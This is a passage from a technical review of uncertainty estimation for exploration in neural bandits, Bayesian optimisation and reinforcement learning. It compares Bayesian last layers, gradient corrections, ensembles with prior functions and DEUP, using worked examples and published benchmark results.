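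Harrison and colleagues compared methods on six standard regression datasets by negative log-likelihood on new data, where lower is better. Their method beat a last layer trained with the exact Bayesian objective on three datasets, lost on two and tied on one. An ensemble did better than both on all six.

On CIFAR-10, a variational last layer raised accuracy from 95.8% to 96.4% and made the network better at telling these images from photographs of house numbers. But the second test scored each image by its highest class probability, not its epistemic variance, so it provides little evidence about whether $S$ is right.

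### Two options with the same features

A last layer can distinguish options only if the earlier layers do. For example, a tiny network for the enzyme search might take as input the amino acid at one position in the protein. Variants A and B have different amino acids there. The network multiplies the input by a first-layer weight, $u_A$ for variant A or $u_B$ for variant B, and then by an output weight $v$. If all three weights equal 1 after training, the last-layer feature is 1 for both variants, but the gradients of the output with respect to $(v, u_A, u_B)$ are (1, 1, 0) for A and (1, 0, 1) for B.

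After nine trials of A, with prior and noise variances of 1, the last-layer variance is $1/(9+1) = 0.1$ for both variants, even though the agent has never tried B. Thompson sampling cannot correct this, because every draw of $v$ gives the two variants the same value.

With all the gradients, the variance is

$$2 - \frac{9 \times 1^2}{1 + 9 \times 2} \approx 1.53$$

for B and $2/19 \approx 0.105$ for A. Of B's variance, 1 comes from $u_B$, which no trial has tested. The rest comes from $v$, because trials of A reveal only the combined effect of $v$ and $u_A$. After 99 trials of A, B's variance is still 1.50, while the last layer gives 0.01.

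This can easily happen in a real search. If the other positions made all the measured variants inactive, swapping the amino acid at one position would have no visible effect. The network could then learn to ignore that position, and the last layer could not represent uncertainty about whether it matters. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) makes the related criticism that variational last layers capture uncertainty only in the linear output and forecast it poorly when data are sparse.

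A second problem arises even when the features differ, because a layer with $r$ features has only $r$ output weights to learn. If the trials have provided 100 units of information in every direction of feature space and the prior adds 1, no option whose features have length 1 can have a variance above 1/101, however much it differs from the options already tried. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows this problem in a related model with a fixed number of features. In a gap between two groups of training points, the model's uncertainty was wide with 1,000 points and very narrow with a million, although none of the added points fell in the gap.

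### Why training merges features

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps different inputs to the same features. Ordinary classifier training encourages this because the network only needs to tell the classes apart. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects feature collapse to a pattern seen late in training, when inputs from the same class have similar or identical features.

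Training with a Bayesian objective doesn't necessarily stop a network from giving different inputs the same features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues studied Gaussian processes that take a network's features as input. The training objective includes a complexity penalty, $\tfrac12\log\det(K + \sigma^2 I)$, where $K$ holds the inner products or other similarities between the features of the training inputs. For two inputs with features of length 1, inner product $\rho$ and noise variance 1, the determinant is $4 - \rho^2$. It falls from 4 when the features are unrelated to 3 when they are identical. Merging the features therefore lowers the penalty, which improves the objective as long as the predictions still fit.

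The variational objective creates the same incentive, because it equals the exact Bayesian objective when $q$ is the exact posterior. Harrison and colleagues expected this incentive to make the posterior too narrow, but report that the randomness of training on small batches prevented that in practice.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues address this by limiting how far the network can shrink or stretch the distances between inputs. They use residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. They trained models on CIFAR-10 and tested how well uncertainty separated these images from photographs of house numbers. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random house-number image gets higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is chance. With the constraints, AUROC rose from 0.498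 to 0.959 for one model and from 0.876 to 0.958 for another. The constrained and unconstrained versions also used different types of network, so some of the gain may come from that difference.

The remedy also makes it harder for a surrogate to learn that two amino acids really are interchangeable. Only more data can show whether merging two inputs was correct.

An ensemble of networks with Bayesian output layers is another option, because each network learns its own features. In the tiny network without a weight penalty, each member keeps its random initial $u_B$ until the agent tries B, so the members give B different features. *Bayesian Linear Regression on Deep Representations* (Moberg, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) compared such an ensemble with simpler methods on ten regression datasets. One network with a Bayesian output layer predicted about as well as an ordinary ensemble of five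 networks, and an ensemble of five networks with Bayesian output layers did better than either on most datasets.

### Adding the earlier layers back

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues try to recover the missing uncertainty without the full gradient matrix. Let $\psi(x)$ be the gradient with respect to all weights before the last layer. Their method finds the matrix $C$ that best predicts these gradients from the last-layer features, by minimising

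$$\sum_{i=1}^n \big\|\psi(x_i) - C\,\phi(x_i)\big\|^2,$$

and then uses $C\phi(x)$ in place of $\psi(x)$. After some algebra, the epistemic variance becomes

$$\phi(x)^\top\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top + \big(I + C^\top C\big)^{-1}\right)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

A standard last layer with a prior variance of 1 has $I$ in place of $(I + C^\top C)^{-1}$. The correction therefore widens the prior on the output weights, with a shape learned from the gradients. Since $C^\top C$ can only add to $I$, the new prior is never more informative than the old one. This proves the paper's main theorem, that the corrected variance is never smaller than the standard one.

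But the formula depends on $x$ only through $\phi(x)$, so options with identical last-layer features still get identical variances. In the tiny network, all nine trials are of A, so the method learns that a feature of 1 goes with the earlier gradients (1, 0). This gives $C^\top C = 1$, and both variants have a variance of $1/(9 + \tfrac12)$:

| Method | A, nine trials | B, untried |
|---|---|---|
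| Last layer | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Last layer with the correction | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| All gradients | 0.105 | 1.526 |

The correction gives exactly the right answer for A and hardly changes the answer for B. No check on the training data would reveal the error for B, because A's gradient is predicted perfectly. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that the error in the variance is small if $C$ predicts the earlier gradients well at both the training inputs and the new inputs. They also find that a few directions account for most of the variation in their networks' gradients, but acknowledge that the last-layer features may not capture those directions.

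Directions of feature space without data are also a problem, because the least-squares fit has no unique solution there. For images, an added penalty on large entries of $C$ makes the correction zero in these directions, so the variance returns to the standard value.

To save computation, the method can use a random subset of the data to estimate $C$ and the sum in the formula, scaling the sum up to the size of the full dataset. A theorem bounds the resulting error in terms of the subset's size, regardless of how large the full dataset is. But for 50 features and 95% confidence, the theorem requires a subset of more than three million points, far more than any of the regression datasets contained.

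The subsets still worked well in most tests. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on five regression datasets, averaged over 20 runs:

| Method | Boston | Concrete | Energy | Power | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 2.78 | 3.39 | 0.92 | 2.82 | 1.03 |
| With the correction | 2.61 | 3.10 | 0.75 | 2.78 | 1.00 |
| With the correction, 40% of the data | 2.62 | 3.10 | 0.78 | 2.78 | 1.01 |
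| Variational last layer | 2.75 | 3.19 | 0.74 | 2.78 | 1.05 |
| Ensemble | 2.48 | 3.15 | 0.94 | 2.75 | 0.98 |

The correction improved on the standard layer every time, but the Boston result is uncertain. In a separate test of subset sizes, the Boston score was between 2.79 and 2.83 for every size from 30% to 90%, no better than the standard layer. The comparison also doesn't include a standard layer with a tuned prior variance. With one feature, the correction has exactly the same effect as increasing the prior variance, so tuning that variance might achieve some of the gain more simply.

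The correction also helped the models recognise unfamiliar data. For models trained on red wines, it raised the AUROC for detecting white wines from 0.88 to 0.96, while a variational last layer scored 0.95. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 for detecting images of house numbers, and from 0.62 to 0.65 for detecting images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. Both gains on images are about as large as the variation between runs.

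### Evidence that the last layer is enough

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares last-layer features with full gradients on nine regression datasets, four image tasks and GPT-2, a small language model, trained to classify film reviews. The last layer had the better likelihood on seven of the nine regression datasets, mostly by less than the variation between runs. Neither method was consistently better on the image tasks. On the film reviews, the scores for how well uncertainty identified errors were 0.823 and 0.842, a difference within the variation between runs. The last layer took 16 minutes there, and full gradients took two and a half hours.

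The theory covers networks with random weights. It finds that the last layer fits worse than full gradients in one case, common in practice, where the data points far outnumber the units in a layer. In experiments this gap disappeared after training, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. The measure of fit adds a penalty for errors on the training data to a penalty that grows with the model's variance. A trained network makes almost no errors on its training data, so only the variance penalty remains. With the same prior scale, full gradients always have at least as much variance as the last layer, so they cannot score better, even if the extra variance is justified.

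The scale of the prior helps reconcile the two papers. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues keep the prior variance of each weight at 1, so leaving out weights must reduce the total uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues' theory lets each method use its own best prior scale, which can correct variances that are too low by a similar factor everywhere. Changing the scale can't correct a variance that is too low only at B, because multiplying the last-layer variances by 15 would correct B's and make A's far too large.

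The test data behind the average scores may contain few such pairs, and Wilson and colleagues did not test agents that choose their own data. I would therefore trust their result more for familiar kinds of input than for exploration.

### Setting the noise level

Even with perfect features, the posterior depends on the assumed noise variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose A and B now have separate features, and the true noise variance is 1. Nine trials of A have averaged 0.5, and a single trial of B has returned −1. The table gives each posterior mean with its standard deviation:

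| Assumed noise variance | A | B | Chance that Thompson sampling picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | −0.99 ± 0.10 | almost zero |
| 1 (correct) | 0.45 ± 0.32 | −0.50 ± 0.71 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.04 ± 0.96 | −0.01 ± 1.00 | 49% |

If the assumed noise is too low, the agent abandons B after one unlucky trial. If it is too high, the agent learns almost nothing from ten trials and chooses nearly at random.

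The noise variance is hard to estimate with a neural network. The network learns its features from the training outcomes, so its errors on the training data can be much smaller than the real noise. Errors on held-out data overestimate the noise because they also include error from what the model hasn't learned.

Researchers handle the noise level in several ways. Snoek and colleagues average the predictions over many plausible noise levels instead of choosing one. Riquelme and colleagues keep a posterior over the noise variance of each action, and Harrison and colleagues learn a single value during training. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use held-out errors for some regression tests, a fixed value of 0.1 for images, and the average of recent squared prediction errors for bandit tests. In the bandit tests, a surprising reward from one option therefore temporarily widens the posterior for all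 of them.

Moberg and colleagues let the noise differ between inputs. Their network has a second output that predicts the noise variance, and the regression weights each trial by the inverse of this prediction. The predicted noise at an untried option does not affect the epistemic variance there, because the regression uses only the predictions at past trials. This avoids the worst fault of using the second output as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. But the second output learns from the same training errors as the rest of the network, so it can also underestimate the noise and make the posterior too narrow.

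## Which methods explore best in direct comparisons, and what do the tests miss?

In 2018, Riquelme and colleagues ran more than 50 agents on the same set of contextual bandits, most of which they built from real datasets. The neural agents all used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, so they differed mainly in how they approximated the posterior for Thompson sampling. They ran each problem 50 times, shuffling the contexts each time. An agent's score was its regret as a percentage of the regret from random play, so lower is better.

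Most algorithms appeared in three versions, one with settings that the team guessed in advance and two with settings tuned on a single dataset. The table gives average ranks, where a lower number is better:

| How the agent explores | Guessed settings | Best of the three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian linear regression on the raw inputs | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Bayesian output layer (NeuralLinear) | 22.0 | 17.4 |
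| Ensemble on resampled data | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Network with occasional random actions | 23.6 | 23.2 |
| Random noise added to the trained weights | 27.4 | 20.9 |
| Greedy network, no deliberate exploration | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Dropout | 30.5 | 20.3 |
| Variational posterior over all weights | 39.8 | 34.4 |

The variational agent, which learns a mean and a variance for every weight by gradient descent, did much worse than the greedy network. Tuning moved dropout up ten places, so the settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. The team did not test a network that used dropout only during training, so some of dropout's success may come from better predictions rather than better exploration.

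Linear regression has the best average rank, but ranks don't show how large the differences are. On data from space shuttle flights, its regret was 7.3% of the regret from random play, against 0.9% for NeuralLinear. On stock prices, where the team had defined the rewards as linear combinations of the inputs, its regret was 5.7%, against 11.4% for NeuralLinear. The method of Mandt and colleagues, which sets the training step size so that the weights fluctuate by roughly the right amount, was even less consistent. It had the lowest regret of any method on the forest data, at about 22%, but its regret on the stock data was 88%.

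The greedy network did fairly well on many of these problems, and Riquelme and colleagues conclude that random variation in training often provided enough exploration. Most of the datasets also had fixed rewards, so an agent lost little by confusing noise with ignorance. In one exception, the agent decides whether to eat a mushroom, and eating a poisonous one gives +5 or −35 with equal probability. NeuralLinear's regret on this problem was 2.2%, against 5.6% for both dropout and the ensemble and 6.7% for the greedy network.

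### A poor posterior collects poor data

In ordinary prediction tasks, every method learns from the same data, but in a bandit, an agent's posterior influences its choices, which determine what it learns next. Riquelme and colleagues demonstrated this effect in a bandit with six actions whose rewards were linear in 20 features. One agent used the exact posterior and another used an approximation that ignored correlations between weights. After 500 rounds, their posteriors differed considerably. The same approximation came much closer to the exact posterior when fitted to the exact agent's data, so part of the difference came from the data each agent had collected.

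This makes it risky to judge an agent's posterior on the agent's own data. If an agent keeps choosing one mediocre action, its approximate posterior may be very close to the exact posterior for those data even though the agent loses reward every round. The two match because both are narrow for that action and near the prior for all the others.

The direction of the error matters too. There are two common ways to ignore correlations. One keeps the diagonal of the information matrix and inverts it, as NeuralUCB and NeuralTS often do. The other inverts the full matrix first and keeps the diagonal of the resulting covariance. For the earlier example, in which an agent has tried an option with features (1, 1) nine times, they give:

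| Option's features | Exact variance | Diagonal of the information | Diagonal of the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), tried nine times | 0.105 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| (1, −1), untried | 2 | 0.2 | 1.05 |

An agent that keeps only the diagonal of the information matrix greatly underestimates its uncertainty about the untried option. If it keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix instead, it overestimates its uncertainty about the familiar option tenfold, so it continues to explore that option.

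On the bandits from real data, the overconfident version ranked almost as well as exact linear regression, with an average rank of 14.3 compared with 13.9. The version that over-explored had an average rank of 33.1. In one simulation with 20 actions, the overconfident agent beat the exact posterior. But an agent can do well on problems that need little exploration even if its posterior is much too narrow, so these results don't show that overconfidence is harmless.

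### The wheel bandit

Riquelme and colleagues designed the wheel bandit to require more exploration. Each situation is a random point in a disc of radius 1, and there are five actions. The safe action has an average reward of 1.2 everywhere. The other four have an average reward of 1.0 inside a circle of radius $\delta$. In the ring outside that circle, one of the four has an average reward of 50, and which one depends on the quarter of the disc. The reward noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The ring contains a fraction $1-\delta^2$ of the points, which is 75% for $\delta = 0.5$ and 2% for $\delta = 0.99$.

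At $\delta = 0.99$, an agent can easily miss the large rewards altogether. Every agent in the 2018 study began by trying each action three times, and the chance that any of those trials found a reward of 50 was about 6%. After that, the safe action usually looked best. Yet missing a reward of 50 loses 48.8, which is 244 times the 0.2 lost by trying another action inside the circle.

The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret from random play, and the year each team published its result. The first row follows from the definition of the problem.

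| Method | Year | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.9$ | $\delta = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safe action | – | 124 | 122 | 104 |
| Greedy network | 2018 | 25.1 | 89.9 | 104.2 |
| Dropout | 2018 | 43.8 | 101.1 | 104.3 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 2018 | 5.9 | 90.6 | 101.8 |
| NeuralLinear | 2018 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 52.6 |
| Linear regression, diagonal covariance | 2018 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 37.8 |
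| Variational output layer | 2024 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 24.4 |
| Standard Bayesian output layer | 2026 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 55.8 |
| Output layer with gradient correction | 2026 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 21.8 |

At $\delta = 0.99$, the greedy network, dropout and the ensemble did about as badly as an agent that always takes the safe action. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's members mostly agreed because large rewards were rare. Prior functions should prevent such agreement, but none of the ensembles here had them.

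An agent can score well on the wheel with an inaccurate model. A linear model cannot represent a reward that jumps from 1 to 50 at the edge of a circle, yet linear regression beat NeuralLinear at $\delta = 0.99$. Linear regression with its full covariance scored 42.6 when the noise level was fixed in advance and 57.9 when the agent learned it. Nearly all early rewards are within 0.03 of their average, so the learned noise level probably became very small and made the agent confident in a wrong model.

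The last two rows come from Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, who averaged over ten runs. They write that they ran the other neural bandit methods in their own code, but in their table they mark the variational and NeuralLinear rows as borrowed from Harrison and colleagues. The NeuralLinear figures in that table are identical to those from 2018. The comparison therefore combines results from different implementations, and only the results for the standard and corrected layers come from the same new experiment.

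Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues conclude that including uncertainty from the earlier layers improves exploration. The variational result casts doubt on that explanation, because the variational method also treats only the output weights as uncertain but scores 24.4, which closes over 90% of the gap between 55.8 and 21.8. The remaining difference is about 1.5 times its standard error, and the variational method did slightly better at $\delta = 0.9$.

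A fully trained variational layer has the same posterior as a standard layer when both have the same features, prior and noise level, so its advantage probably comes from a difference in one of these. The gradient correction may also help only by widening the prior. Testing a standard layer with a wider prior would settle this, but the comparison, like the regression tests, doesn't include one.

The noise level alone could have a large effect, because Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues estimate it from recent squared errors. The first reward of 50 produces a squared error of about 2,400, which adds 24 to an average over 100 rounds, although the true noise variance is 0.0001. The agent's posterior therefore widens just after it finds a large reward, while three others remain to be found.

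Even the better methods did not solve the hardest version, $\delta = 0.99$. In the last 500 rounds, the variational agent's regret was still 21% of the regret from random play. An agent that found only three of the four large rewards would have a regret of about 26%.

### Searches with few trials

In black-box optimisation, the agent looks for the best input to an unknown function, usually with at most a few hundred trials. Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023) compared a Gaussian process with several kinds of neural surrogate in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*. They chose trials by expected improvement, the average amount by which an option would beat the best value so far, counting any shortfall as zero. If the best value so far is 0.5, A, with posterior mean 0.45 and variance 0.1, has an expected improvement of 0.10. Untried B, with mean 0 and variance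 1, has an expected improvement of 0.20, so the agent tries B.

No surrogate performed best on every problem. On standard mathematical test functions, the Gaussian process was hard to beat. Its closest rival was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally demanding method that draws complete sets of network weights from an approximate posterior. On real applications, neural surrogates clearly did best at pest control, while the Gaussian process did best at planning mobile phone coverage and landing a simulated spacecraft. Ensembles did poorly on many problems but improved greatly with more trials, which suggests that they had been short of data.

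Infinitely wide Bayesian networks were the best surrogates in high dimensions. These are Gaussian processes whose kernel comes from a network's architecture, so they don't learn features. They outperformed the others on functions drawn from random networks and on setting a small network's weights to copy a larger network. With so few trials, a suitable prior apparently helped more than the ability to learn features.

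Li and colleagues also tested predictions and uncertainty separately by combining one surrogate's mean with another's uncertainty. Infinitely wide networks and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo often had better means than the Gaussian process, but the Gaussian process had better uncertainty. A neural surrogate can therefore outperform a Gaussian process in a search because its predictions are better, even if its uncertainty estimates are worse.

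*Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training* (Brunzema, Jordahn and colleagues, 2024) tested the variational output layer in the same kind of search. The layer roughly matched the Gaussian process on standard low-dimensional functions. On three harder problems, with 12, 25 and 200 inputs, the variational layer and a last-layer Laplace approximation were the most consistent surrogates under Thompson sampling. The ranking was less clear under expected improvement, where the Gaussian process did well on the 200-input problem and the infinitely wide network did well on pest control.

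Ensembles performed much better here than in the earlier study. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the two teams used different selection rules and Li and colleagues chose more trials at a time. Brunzema and colleagues trained five networks with a penalty on large weights and without prior functions. In a linear model, that penalty removes all disagreement between ensemble members about untried options, so they did not test the strongest kind of ensemble.

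Random restarts, separate from the posterior, may also have helped the variational surrogate explore. In its standard form, the network restarted from random weights after every trial. Brunzema and colleagues found that this often helped exploration, and they compare the benefit to Thompson sampling. Each restart can produce different features, so successive choices come from different models, much as they do when an agent picks a random member of an ensemble.

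Restarting is slow, so they also tested a faster version. It retrains the whole network only when a new outcome is sufficiently unlikely under the current model, and otherwise updates only the output layer with the exact formulas. The faster version saved much of the training time but did slightly worse on the standard functions.

Two papers from 2025 extend the Bayesian output layer. *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization* describes each option in text and uses a pre-trained language model as the surrogate, training a small set of added weights together with a variational output layer. *Multi-modal Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates with Conjugate Last-Layer Estimation* also approximates a posterior over the earlier weights, and uses exact regression formulas for the output layer given any setting of those weights. This could in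 principle represent some of the uncertainty that a Bayesian output layer alone misses.

### Scoring several predictions together

Regret and the best value found both depend on many things besides the uncertainty estimate. Scoring a model's predictions tests the estimate more directly, but scoring them one at a time does not distinguish epistemic uncertainty from noise, which is necessary for exploration.

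In a correct model of an untried option B, B's value has mean 0 and variance 1, and its noise has variance 1. In a wrong model, B's value is exactly 0 and its noise has variance 2. Both models predict that the next outcome has mean 0 and variance 2, so they always get the same score for a single outcome. But an agent using UCB with the wrong model gives B no exploration bonus and may never try it.

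Two outcomes of B reveal the difference. In the correct model they share the same unknown value, so their correlation is 0.5. In the wrong model they are independent. If the correct model is true, its average advantage in log-likelihood over $n$ outcomes of B is

$$\tfrac12\big(n\ln 2 - \ln(n+1)\big).$$

This is 0 for one outcome, 0.14 for two and 2.27 for ten. The joint tests by Dwaracherla and colleagues could detect such a difference because they repeated inputs. If every input were different and unrelated to the others, a joint score would give no information beyond the sum of the single scores.

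Joint predictions for different options also show how the options' values are related, which an agent needs to know. Suppose two untried options each have a predicted mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If their values are unrelated, the better one is worth 0.56 on average. If the options are copies of each other, that average is 0. The separate predictions for each option are the same in both cases, so they can't show that finding the better option is worth the effort only in the first.

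A joint score still leaves out the feedback between an agent's choices and the data it collects. The tester picks the inputs, usually from the same source as the training data, while an exploring agent moves towards inputs where its model predicts unusually good results. If the model is wrong there, the agent will keep choosing inputs that the model gets wrong.

### Errors that all the models share

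An ensemble measures disagreement, but all its members can be wrong in the same way. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that common methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are therefore "fundamentally incomplete". For squared error, their argument starts from a standard formula. If $\hat f(x)$ is the trained model's prediction and $f(x)$ the true value, the expected error on a new outcome is

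$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big).$$

Expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions over all the datasets and random starts that could have occurred. Ensemble disagreement measures some of the variance but none of the bias. If the networks have a second output trained to estimate the noise variance, its estimate also includes the squared bias. For example, if all the networks predict 0.5 where the true value is 1, and the noise variance is 0.01, the second output approaches 0.5² + 0.01 = 0.26.

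Jiménez and colleagues tested this on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. An ensemble failed to fit the oscillations. It overestimated the noise on the left and estimated little epistemic uncertainty there, although that was where it had the most to learn.

They then trained networks on 20 fresh datasets, with ten random starts each, to measure how much predictions vary when both the data and the random start change. Predictions from an ordinary ensemble of ten networks varied less, because all its members had trained on one dataset. Ensembles that resampled the data for each member also underestimated the total variation, even though resampling should help.

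Frozen perturbations and random priors answer part of this objection. In the example where A has nine trials and B has none, let the model predict the posterior mean. If its prior is correct, the expected squared error in each option's value divides as follows:

| | Variance across possible datasets | Squared bias, averaged over the prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, nine trials | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
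| B, untried | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total is the exact posterior variance. Its two parts equal the contributions of target noise and the random anchor in the earlier calculation. In this linear model, frozen perturbations represent the variance and random anchors represent the likely size of the bias, so an ensemble with neither omits both. The table also shows that variation across datasets is a poor standard for exploration, because it assigns no uncertainty to an untried option.

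This answer works only if the model and its prior are right. Suppose the model wrongly assumes that A and B have the same value. After nine trials of A averaging 0.5, it predicts 0.45 for both, with a variance of 0.1. If B's value is unrelated to A's, the expected squared error for B is about 1.2. More ensemble members, better posterior samples and more trials of A would not correct the false assumption.

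Jiménez and colleagues also cite work that questions the division of uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric. Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) found that practical estimates of the two are often strongly correlated, so they may measure nearly the same quantity. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian networks could collapse as the networks grew. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that common definitions of the two terms contradict one another.

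These criticisms apply most strongly to using an estimate as an absolute measure of how far to trust a prediction. Exploration is less demanding in one respect, because an agent mainly needs to know which options are worth another trial. In Bayesian linear regression, the two terms have exact definitions and behave as they should. It is harder to tell whether a neural network's estimates still rank the options correctly when the network's assumptions are wrong. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately.

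### Predicting the error directly

Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP) checks for bias using the model's actual errors. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) defines epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, which is the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. For squared error, the excess risk is $(\hat f(x)-f(x))^2$, which includes both bias and the effects of limited data.

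The method trains a second model, the error predictor, on errors that the main model made on data it had not yet seen. If $e(x)$ is the predicted squared error and $a(x)$ is an estimate of the noise variance, the uncertainty is

$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x).$$

An exploring agent gets these errors without setting data aside. After each trial, it compares the outcome with the main model's prediction and adds the squared error to the error predictor's training data before retraining the main model on that outcome. To get the first errors, Lahlou and colleagues repeatedly hide part of the initial data and measure the main model's error on it.

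This could give untried option B the right uncertainty without a hand-chosen prior. Suppose the agent has tried 20 other new options once each, their values had variance 1 around the predictions, and the noise variance is also 1. The squared errors then average about 2, and subtracting the noise variance gives 1, the correct epistemic variance for B. The estimate is rough, since the average of 20 squared errors has a standard error of about 0.6.

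The method also relies on the error predictor to detect that B is new. A large error at an option usually shrinks once the main model has trained on the result, so old errors soon go out of date. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor inputs beyond the option's description, such as how many data points lie nearby and how uncertain a Gaussian process or an ensemble is there. They found that the description alone was not enough, and that including it with the other inputs helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In practice, the method often corrects another uncertainty estimate instead of replacing it.

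One of their examples shows why the correction can matter. They fitted a Gaussian process to points at both ends of an interval, and its error bands did not contain the true curve in the middle. After they added five more points, the bands almost disappeared everywhere. An error predictor trained on the first model's mistakes gave more reasonable uncertainty estimates and showed where more data would help.

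Lahlou and colleagues report that DEUP improved existing optimisation methods. Their tests had no noise, so they could set the noise estimate $a(x)$ to zero. In noisy tasks, a poor estimate would bring back the noisy-television problem. The agent could estimate the noise by repeating each trial several times and measuring the spread of the results, but this would leave fewer trials for new options.

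The agent also observes errors only at the options it chooses. If it never tries anything like B, the error predictor has to extrapolate the main model's error at B, just as the main model has to extrapolate B's value. DEUP gives one number per option, which is enough for a UCB bonus but doesn't measure whether the main model's errors at two options are likely to occur together. To use Thompson sampling, the agent would still need a way to draw a whole function.

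## Do these methods work with delayed rewards and large language models?

In reinforcement learning, a choice can pay off many steps later. The agent therefore learns the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the expected total of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less. Most methods learn it by temporal-difference learning, which trains $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

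$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the agent would take there, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Part of this target is the network's own estimate, whereas the target in a bandit is an observed outcome. If the agent doesn't know the value of $s'$, it doesn't know the value of $s$ either, however often it has visited $s$.

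Suppose a corridor of empty rooms leads to a door that the agent has never opened. The agent has walked the corridor a hundred times, so it is almost certain about the immediate reward in every room. But the value of entering the corridor depends on what lies behind the door. If the value of opening the door has a standard deviation of 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, the value of entering the corridor ten steps earlier should have a standard deviation of $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. A method that considered only immediate rewards would assign almost no uncertainty to the value of entering, and the agent would have no reason to walk to the door.

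### Following one network for a whole episode

In their 2018 paper on prior functions, Osband and colleagues addressed this with an ensemble of deep Q-networks (DQNs), which predict the value of each action. Network $k$ has a trainable part $f_k$ and a fixed random prior function $p_k$, and it learns from its own target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\,(f_k + p_k)(s',a').$$

Suppose one network values opening the door at 2 and another values it at −1. Training each network on its own estimate gives values of about 1.8 and −0.9 at the entrance to the corridor, so the networks disagree there too. If both trained on the average of their estimates instead, they would agree at the entrance and the uncertainty there would vanish, much as it does when a network trains on independent random targets.

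At the start of each episode (one run of the task), the agent picks a network at random and takes that network's highest-valued actions until the episode ends. If it switched networks at every step, it might start down the corridor with one network and turn back with the next. Each recorded step has a 50% chance of entering each network's training data. This random selection is made once and kept, so it acts as a fixed perturbation of the data.

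Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions was tested on a grid of $N \times N$ cells. The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move to the right gives a penalty of $0.01/N$, except in the bottom right corner, where it gives a reward of 1. The agent can earn this reward only by moving right at every step, and the action that moves it right varies at random from cell to cell. Random exploration takes on the order of $2^N$ episodes to find the reward, which is more than a billion billion for $N = 60$.

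With 20 small networks, the agent solved grids up to $N = 60$, and the number of episodes it needed grew roughly as $N^3$. Ensembles without priors, and ensembles with a penalty pulling the weights towards their random starting values, beat random exploration but failed on large grids. The prior functions matter because nearly everything the agent tries at first reduces its reward. At least one network has to predict a high enough value for an unvisited cell that the agent accepts that loss to reach it.

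The team also modified a standard task in which the agent swings up a pole and balances it, adding a small penalty for moving and giving a reward only when the pole was balanced. Only the ensemble with priors ever achieved a positive total reward. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where hundreds of steps can separate rewards, the size of the prior functions strongly affected how well the agent explored.

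### Priors that are too simple

These methods have proved unreliable elsewhere. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) attribute this unreliability to three causes and propose an agent, DEVOTE, that addresses each one.

The first cause is the prior. Most implementations use a random network of rectified linear units, whose output is often close to a straight line over the range of the data. Because two points determine a straight line, training that cancels such a prior in two clusters of data also nearly cancels it in the gap between them, so the uncertainty there disappears. Diaz-Bone and colleagues demonstrated this on a one-dimensional curve, where an ordinary ensemble also became too confident between the clusters.

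DEVOTE instead adds up many cosine waves with random frequencies and offsets:

$$g(x,z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\,\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(\omega_{z,j}^\top x + b_{z,j}\big).$$

The epistemic index $z$ selects one of several such functions. The programmer sets a length scale $\ell$, and the correlation between the function's values at two points a distance $d$ apart is about $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$. This is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and 0.01 at three, so from the function's value at a data point we can predict almost nothing about its value three length scales away.

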